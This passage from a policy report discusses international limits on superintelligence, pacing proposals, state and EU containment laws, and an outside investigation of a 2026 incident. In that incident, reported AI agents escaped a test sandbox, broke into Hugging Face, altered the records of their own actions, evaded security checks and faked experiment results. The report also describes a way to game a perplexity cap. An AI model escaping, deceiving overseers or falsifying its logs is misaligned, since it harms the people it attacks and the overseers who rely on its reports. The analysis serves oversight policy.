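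Critics also expect review to stifle research. Jordan acknowledges that existing boards can take up researchers' time and money and limit their freedom, and that some researchers respond by evading the rules. A country that restricts its own developers might encourage other countries to speed up. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that the government should fund research into safe AI and leave development unregulated. But the government could fund that research and regulate development too, and a grant for safety research would not have stopped any of the summer's tests.

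Graded review answers the complaint about cost well, provided that most projects need only file a notice or do nothing at all. It answers the complaint less well for cyber evaluations, which would face the strictest review and are also how developers discover that a model is dangerous. If a review board refused too many of these evaluations, everyone would know less about the risks, so it should usually try to make a test safer before forbidding it.

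Sotala and Yampolskiy took these difficulties seriously and still supported regulation, because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They were unsure what form regulation should take.

An authority that can stop AI research can also greatly influence who gets the most powerful AI. A government could halt the work of companies it disliked and exempt its own military projects. Supporters can reply that a few companies already hold this power and answer to almost nobody. But a government also has police and an army, so giving it control of AI might concentrate power further.

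The law could limit the authority's powers, for example by applying the same rules to government laboratories and allowing appeals to an independent court. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that the decisions of many existing review boards are hard to challenge, and Jordan links poor appeal procedures to researchers' frustration and evasion. But if every order had to wait for an appeal, a developer could finish a dangerous test before the court ruled. As one compromise, a small panel could immediately order a pause of a few weeks, but it would have to publish its reasons and get a court's approval for any longer pause.

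## Proposals for international limits and a ban on superintelligence

A national oversight authority has no power beyond its country's borders. If its rules are strict, developers can move their research abroad, and those who stay may lose ground to foreign rivals not bound by them. A system that escaped in one country could also use the internet to do harm in others.

Suppose ten countries each have an independent 1% chance per year of releasing a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This falls only to 9.1% if one country halves its risk, but to 4.9% if all ten do.

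This example makes national rules look weaker than they are, because the risk is not spread evenly across countries. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so strict rules in either country could remove much of the risk. But each government may hesitate to slow its own companies while the other country's companies continue, which is the main reason for seeking an international agreement.

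### An agency modelled on nuclear inspection

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The AI agency would cover any project above a set level of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. It could also set security requirements, which in principle could include an air gap. Companies would first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them.

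Altman and colleagues did not want to prevent superintelligence, because they expected enormous benefits from it and thought that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki again called for an international body that could slow development if necessary.

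The IAEA is an imperfect model because it can't make a country comply. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency with the same powers could report publicly that a government was running an unsafe project, but other governments would have to stop the project.

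### Treaties to prevent superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in October 2024 by members of the campaign group ControlAI, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. National laws would come first, followed by a treaty, new international institutions and a joint research laboratory. Several of its rules would forbid developers from building AI systems with particular abilities, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of their environment.

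The rule about escape would limit how capable models can be, whereas most security work tries to strengthen their sandboxes. This would avoid relying on isolation that a superintelligence might defeat. But the rule would be hard to apply to the models of 2026. A model that can find flaws in a customer's software can probably find some in its own sandbox, so a strict reading might ban many of the tools that defenders use. A developer would also have to test whether a new model could escape, and that test is safe only if the sandbox can contain the model.

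The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's work, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit training by the number of calculations used:

- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to declare the training and accept monitoring.
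- Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³.

A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six calculations per weight for every token. With as much text as Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1 (30 trillion tokens), a developer would reach the ceiling at:

10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.6 billion weights

Today's leading models are many times larger. The draft would let people keep using existing AI that is considered safe, but would stop companies from training successors to their best models in the usual way.

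MIRI would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, the ceiling would become less effective every year. If better methods tripled what developers could achieve with the same computing power each year, after three years a training run at the ceiling would achieve as much as one 27 times as large would today. The logic is sound, but this is the hardest part of the draft to accept, because governments would have to police ordinary computer science, including what researchers told one another.

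If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members could take "protective actions" against it, whether or not it had joined. These could escalate from trade restrictions to disabling its facilities by force. MIRI acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark, published a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and "strong public buy-in". People with very different politics could sign the statement because it had no treaty text to argue about. But it doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus existed. LeCun thinks the fears are mistaken, while Yampolskiy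 thinks complete safety is impossible, so a strict standard might never be met and a loose one could end the prohibition too early.

### The turn to pacing in 2026

A week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary. They worried that AI would take over AI research, so that human working speed no longer limited progress. According to Notebookcheck, they wanted any slowdown to be global and verifiable, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, cited two tests of AI hacking as his reasons for signing. One was ExploitGym, the benchmark in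 the July incident.

Altman was changing his mind too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society strengthened its defences. In September, the main legislators behind three state AI laws wrote a letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asking the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

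That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable could take over much of the internet.

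His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that later in September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

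*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts Amodei's complaint about a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. It points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. A limit that held everyone near their current positions would benefit whoever was ahead. That doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, but it is a good reason to let someone other than the leading company set the limit.

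### OpenAI's proposed measure and Anthropic's reply

To set a limit on capability, the companies need a way to measure it. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the calculation uses the probability p that it gave to the one that actually came next:

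loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code, where a lower loss is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when the company's models began solving open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model's uncertainty was typically equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, so the whole advance looks small on this scale, a reduction of about 0.6 tokens.

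Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded on the idea on 30 November. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

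The main problem with this measure is that perplexity does not reflect progress made after pre-training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's own figures, despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pre-training, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed GPT-5.2. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so nobody would have known where to set the limit.

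Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company tests on its own code, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A limit on pre-training would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he said "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief).

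His figures show how much reinforcement learning can add to a model's capability. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later model, o3, reached 149 with roughly the same loss. The events of the summer support Kaplan's warning, since OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning that had rewarded cheating.

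Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe two further problems. First, a company could cheat by making a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit, however capable it was. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Second, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted.

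Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if an independent third party enforces it. A shared set of test data could make the companies' scores comparable. They think the time gained would probably be worth the faster progress afterwards, and that companies could add limits on other kinds of training later. This answers most of the objections well, but it is less convincing about reinforcement learning, because they also think that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, limits on that training could come too late. MIRI's separate ceiling for further training addresses this gap directly, though it limits the computing power used, not what the model learns to do.

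### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What would lift the limit | What happens to a country that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues, 2023 | Projects above a threshold | An international agency | Projects may continue if they meet its standards | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence and abilities such as escape | National regulators, then treaty bodies | About 20 years of building institutions and safety science | It stays outside the joint laboratory |
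| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the US and China | Confidence that development can continue safely | Trade restrictions and, at the extreme, force |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | All development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Amodei, 2026 | The speed of progress | Companies and democratic governments, then wider talks | Enough time to make models safe, confirmed by outside evaluators | The US keeps its export controls |
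| OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026 | Capability relative to people | Developers, by agreement | Proof of adequate safeguards at each step | Not specified |

Whether the gaps in the last column matter depends on the kind of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison in the Axios headline, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone slowed down. A promise to slow down is then worthless unless somebody punishes those who break it. But developers who expect a careless race to end in catastrophe may want to slow down if they can be sure that their rivals will too. They would need reliable information about one another more than punishments. The signers of the July statement seem to see their situation this way, since they asked for a verifiable slowdown. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would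 see only the advantage of continuing, and an agreement without penalties would not stop it.

### The case against international limits

Critics' most direct objection is that delaying superintelligence would let people die who could have been saved. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.07 percentage points to save as many people on average.

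This bar is easy to meet for anyone who thinks the risk is 10% and that researchers would use the time well, but hard to meet for people like LeCun, who think the risk is negligible. Limits also sacrifice fewer benefits if they leave useful systems alone, since a medical model trained only on proteins might bring many of the same benefits. The objection is therefore strongest against MIRI's low ceiling and weakest against a limit that applies only to systems far beyond human ability.

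Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. A treaty that included China would address this concern if both sides kept to it. If only the careful countries joined, they would slow down and the others would get ahead. Force is an unattractive remedy because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war that killed more people than most AI accidents. The threat of force might work against a small state, but the United States and China would both have to prefer an agreement to racing.

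An international agreement could be dangerous even if it worked. OpenAI argues in its November essay that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and a global authority would deliberately remove much of that competition. Nobody could escape a global regulator by moving to another country, as people can with a national one. If one government or faction captured the authority, it could decide who was allowed to build superintelligence, and perhaps build one itself, with no rival left to resist.

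Separating the power to forbid advanced AI from the power to build it would reduce this danger. MIRI's coalition would mostly forbid it. The joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path* is riskier, because whoever controlled it might control the only advanced AI in the world. The members could also make the limits harder to loosen than to tighten, as in the Guillotine design. But if loosening them required every member's consent, a single government could keep the ban in place indefinitely, even after nearly everyone else agreed that superintelligence was safe to build.

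## Laws and bills on containing AI models

International limits on AI are still proposals, but a few governments have passed laws that affect how developers contain their models. California's and the European Union's were in force in December 2026, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report certain accidents to officials. None of the three requires a developer to keep a powerful model offline. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, including a power to shut a model down.

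### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It covers "frontier models" both before and after release. These are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any reinforcement learning. That threshold is 100 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, so the law applies only to the largest models. The strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

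A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Two of the ten topics it must cover bear directly on confinement:

- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised changes or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders
- how it manages catastrophic risk from models that it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

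The law sets no minimum standard for either, so a company could publish weak measures and still comply. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law wouldn't stop a company from dropping a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

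The security duty, like a cap on outbound data, would do little about incidents like those of 2026, because it concerns only the weights. The duty on internal use is more relevant, but it covers only catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

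Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which apply just to large developers.

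Employees may know about a problem long before any official does, as they did at OpenAI in late May. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It also protects them when they report a violation of the act, which may be easier to show.

### New York's RAISE Act

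New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) copies most of California's law, including its size thresholds, its duties on unreleased weights and internal use, and its definition of a critical safety incident.

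New York gives developers much less time to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that one has happened, or know enough to reasonably believe that it has. The same 24-hour rule applies to imminent danger. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is weaker than a safety licence because the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety measures, and the act gives the regulator no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of revenue for a company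 just above the $500 million threshold.

The regulator's power to make new rules may prove more important. It can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it might be able to ask for reports of less serious escapes without a new law.

The regulator, DIGIT, is an office within the Department of Financial Services. It opened registration on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul has said the state could also look into an AI "kill switch".

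### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, providers must secure the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

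The EU's fines are much larger than those in the United States. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice supplies the deadlines that the act leaves vague. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, can use it to show that they comply. The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm, and it starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

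| Kind of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code covers a serious cyberattack even if nobody is hurt, so it fits the July attack on Hugging Face better than either state law. But the duty to report may not have applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and that the model mainly responsible was never on the market. The act also generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

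One possible reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for a small share of the activity, and OpenAI may have had to report that share if it was already selling the model in Europe. Another is that the code asks companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That is sensible for safety, but a voluntary code probably can't extend the act to models that the act excludes.

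The exclusion is reasonable for research that stays in the laboratory, but it makes little sense for a model that has broken into someone else's computers, because the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model has been released.

### Applying the rules to an escape during a test

Suppose a large developer with offices in California and New York is testing an unreleased frontier model. The model gets out of its sandbox and reaches the internet. Under both state laws, this is not enough to require an incident report. The developer must report only if one of four things has happened:

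1. Somebody accessed, changed or took the weights without permission, and this led to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialised and caused harm.
3. The developer lost control of the model, and this caused death or injury.
4. The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happened in a test designed to bring out such deception.

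The answer therefore depends on what the model does once it is online.

| What the model does | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads public web pages | No report | No report |
| Breaks into a company and does $5 million of damage | No report for the damage alone | No report for the damage alone |
| Deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | 15 days, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |
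| Gets out of control and injures someone | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Carries out a cyberattack by itself that does $2 billion of property damage | 15 days | 72 hours |

In the last three cases, the 24-hour rule also applies if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The July attack caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage, so only the rule about deception could apply. Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, and The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research found them evading automated security checks. The test was also designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But OpenAI would have to decide whether this behaviour showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and its lawyers could probably defend either answer.

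If OpenAI had been required to report the escape itself, the authorities could have known much sooner. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. A 15-day deadline, counted from the end of May, would have fallen on 15 June, almost four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour limit, had it applied then, would have required a report by about 3 June.

For containment, the main weakness of both state laws is that they define incidents largely by the harm done, so reports will often come only after the best time to intervene. Requiring a report of every unexpected connection would be too broad, since a small office could not investigate thousands of harmless configuration mistakes. A better rule might require a report whenever a model takes an unauthorised action on a computer outside the developer's control. This would exclude the harmless mistakes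 but include a break-in that did little damage.

Neither state law requires the developer to notify the company attacked by its model, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. Both laws exempt the developer's report from public records requests, so the public would not see it. The regulators will instead publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

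Neither law lets the regulator order a halt, though the attorney general can seek penalties afterwards. In the EU, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market, but this power may not help with a model that has never been on the market.

The federal government can restrict models indirectly through export controls. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed such controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said this followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. This shows that the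 government can interrupt a product quickly, but it is much less clear that export controls could stop an internal test run by American staff.

### California's suit and the federal inquiry

An official who wants to stop a test can also sue under older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law.

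The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The state still has to prove these allegations.

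According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap is a good reason to require disclosure by law, but the count is a poor measure of danger unless we know how serious each incident was. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

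The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces. The second point is a fair argument for industry-wide rules but a weaker defence of OpenAI's own tests, since a common practice can still be careless.

The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would be:

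80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This amount would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer misled by a false statement. Court orders are still likely to matter more, because a judge could require particular safeguards or forbid certain tests until OpenAI had them.

The state's two legal theories have different weaknesses. A claim that OpenAI misled people avoids SB 53's high threshold for harm, but it depends on what the company had promised. A developer that made only vague promises about its sandboxes would be harder to sue, so this kind of enforcement might lead companies to say less. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but it requires interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and OpenAI can argue that an attack on a few companies does not qualify. To meet this objection,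 the state argues in its complaint that a future loss of control could put almost any computer system at risk.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). On 26 October, the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

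The FTC can investigate companies across the country, while Bonta's suit concerns one developer. But the agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which includes no specific rules on sandboxes or unreleased models. Its demands are for evidence and don't stop any research by themselves.

General law is also slow. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, and a contested case can last years. That delay may be acceptable for punishing a company or changing its practices, but a lawsuit is not much use while agents are still loose.

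### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would fill some of these gaps, but none had become law by mid-September. Early that month, Sabin (2026) noted in *A new House bill tackles AI agent security after Hugging Face hack* that AI bills had made little progress in Congress.

| Proposal | Latest reported stage | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Shutdown orders in emergencies |
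| Stop Rogue AI Act | House sponsors announced it on 3 September | None; it sets security standards |
| Containment language for the FRONTIER Act | A House member was seeking it in August | Depends on the wording |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | Orders blocking a release |

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI models to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill days after OpenAI took responsibility for the July attack. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce. Companies would also have to report incidents to the government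 and keep the evidence investigators would need.

A company without a working switch could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order could face up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules covered. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill.

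A government power to order shutdowns would probably not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI could already turn off its own agents, but it did not link them to the break-in at Hugging Face until about a week after it happened. The government could not have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack that nobody had identified. The power would be more useful if a company knew that its model was causing harm and wanted to keep running it. It would not stop a model whose weights had already been copied to someone else's computers.

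Another objection to the bill is that a government could use an oversight authority against companies it disliked. Stan points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Requiring consultation with other officials is a modest safeguard, because they serve the same president.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is a milder bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. The standards would cover checking what agents do and keeping both logs that nobody can secretly alter and an up-to-date list of all agents.

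Most organisations could ignore the standards, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The bill's supporters include the security company Palo Alto Networks, the web-hosting company GoDaddy and the Alliance for Secure AI. Better logs could help a company like Hugging Face identify an intruder sooner. But the bill is mainly about deploying agents, so it would offer less protection against a developer's own tests.

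Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containment to the FRONTIER Act after the OpenAI incident, Kelley reported in August (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). He also wanted a September markup, a committee session for amending a bill and voting on it. A rule requiring outside testing before a dangerous evaluation would add a great deal to the state laws, whereas one that merely required a company to describe its sandboxes would add little.

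The Senate proposal could have the widest effect. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how strong this power should be or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

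The draft would also override state AI laws, as the White House wants. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

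The White House's concern about duplication is reasonable, because reporting the same accident to a second state under a different deadline does not improve safety. Both state laws already let their regulators accept equivalent federal reports. But a power to block releases does not cover a model that is still in testing. If Congress replaced the state laws with that power alone, officials could block a dangerous release but would lose the few rules that now apply to models used only inside a company. The duty of care might make up for this if it covered development as well as release.

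## Whether an outside authority could check and enforce containment

The power to stop a dangerous model is of little use to officials who can't find out what it is doing. Supporters of an oversight authority think inspectors could learn enough to enforce containment rules. Many opponents expect that inspectors would see only what companies chose to show them, and that developers elsewhere would continue their work unchanged.

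### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

The best test so far is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July attack. According to Greenblatt, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned for two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily. It chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from its last week. This left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. None covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information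 from the report, except the general terms of the investigation. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they flagged.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They needed it because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. AI agents did much of the reading, though the investigators considered them much less reliable than human researchers. The main model they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI reader summarised a malicious change to a private code repository without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no evidence that the omission was deliberate.

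At least 96 transcripts also contained results that the July agents had faked. The investigators found small faked experiments but could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. An inspector therefore can't rely on a log unless the model has no access to the system that writes it.

METR had published its own list of the access such an investigation needs on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the list, which goes well beyond what the investigators got:

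| Access METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts | Transcripts for most agents on the main message board, within the agreed dates |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
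| Automated searches of the training data | Not covered, because training was outside the agreed questions |

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like to retrain models without parts of their training data, to see which parts caused the behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Critics objected to the terms almost at once. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information. The letter also cited nearly 20,000 posts that agents calling themselves OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wants the law to require independent audits. Other critics complained that investigators can't be fully independent if they depend on a company's goodwill for their next visit.

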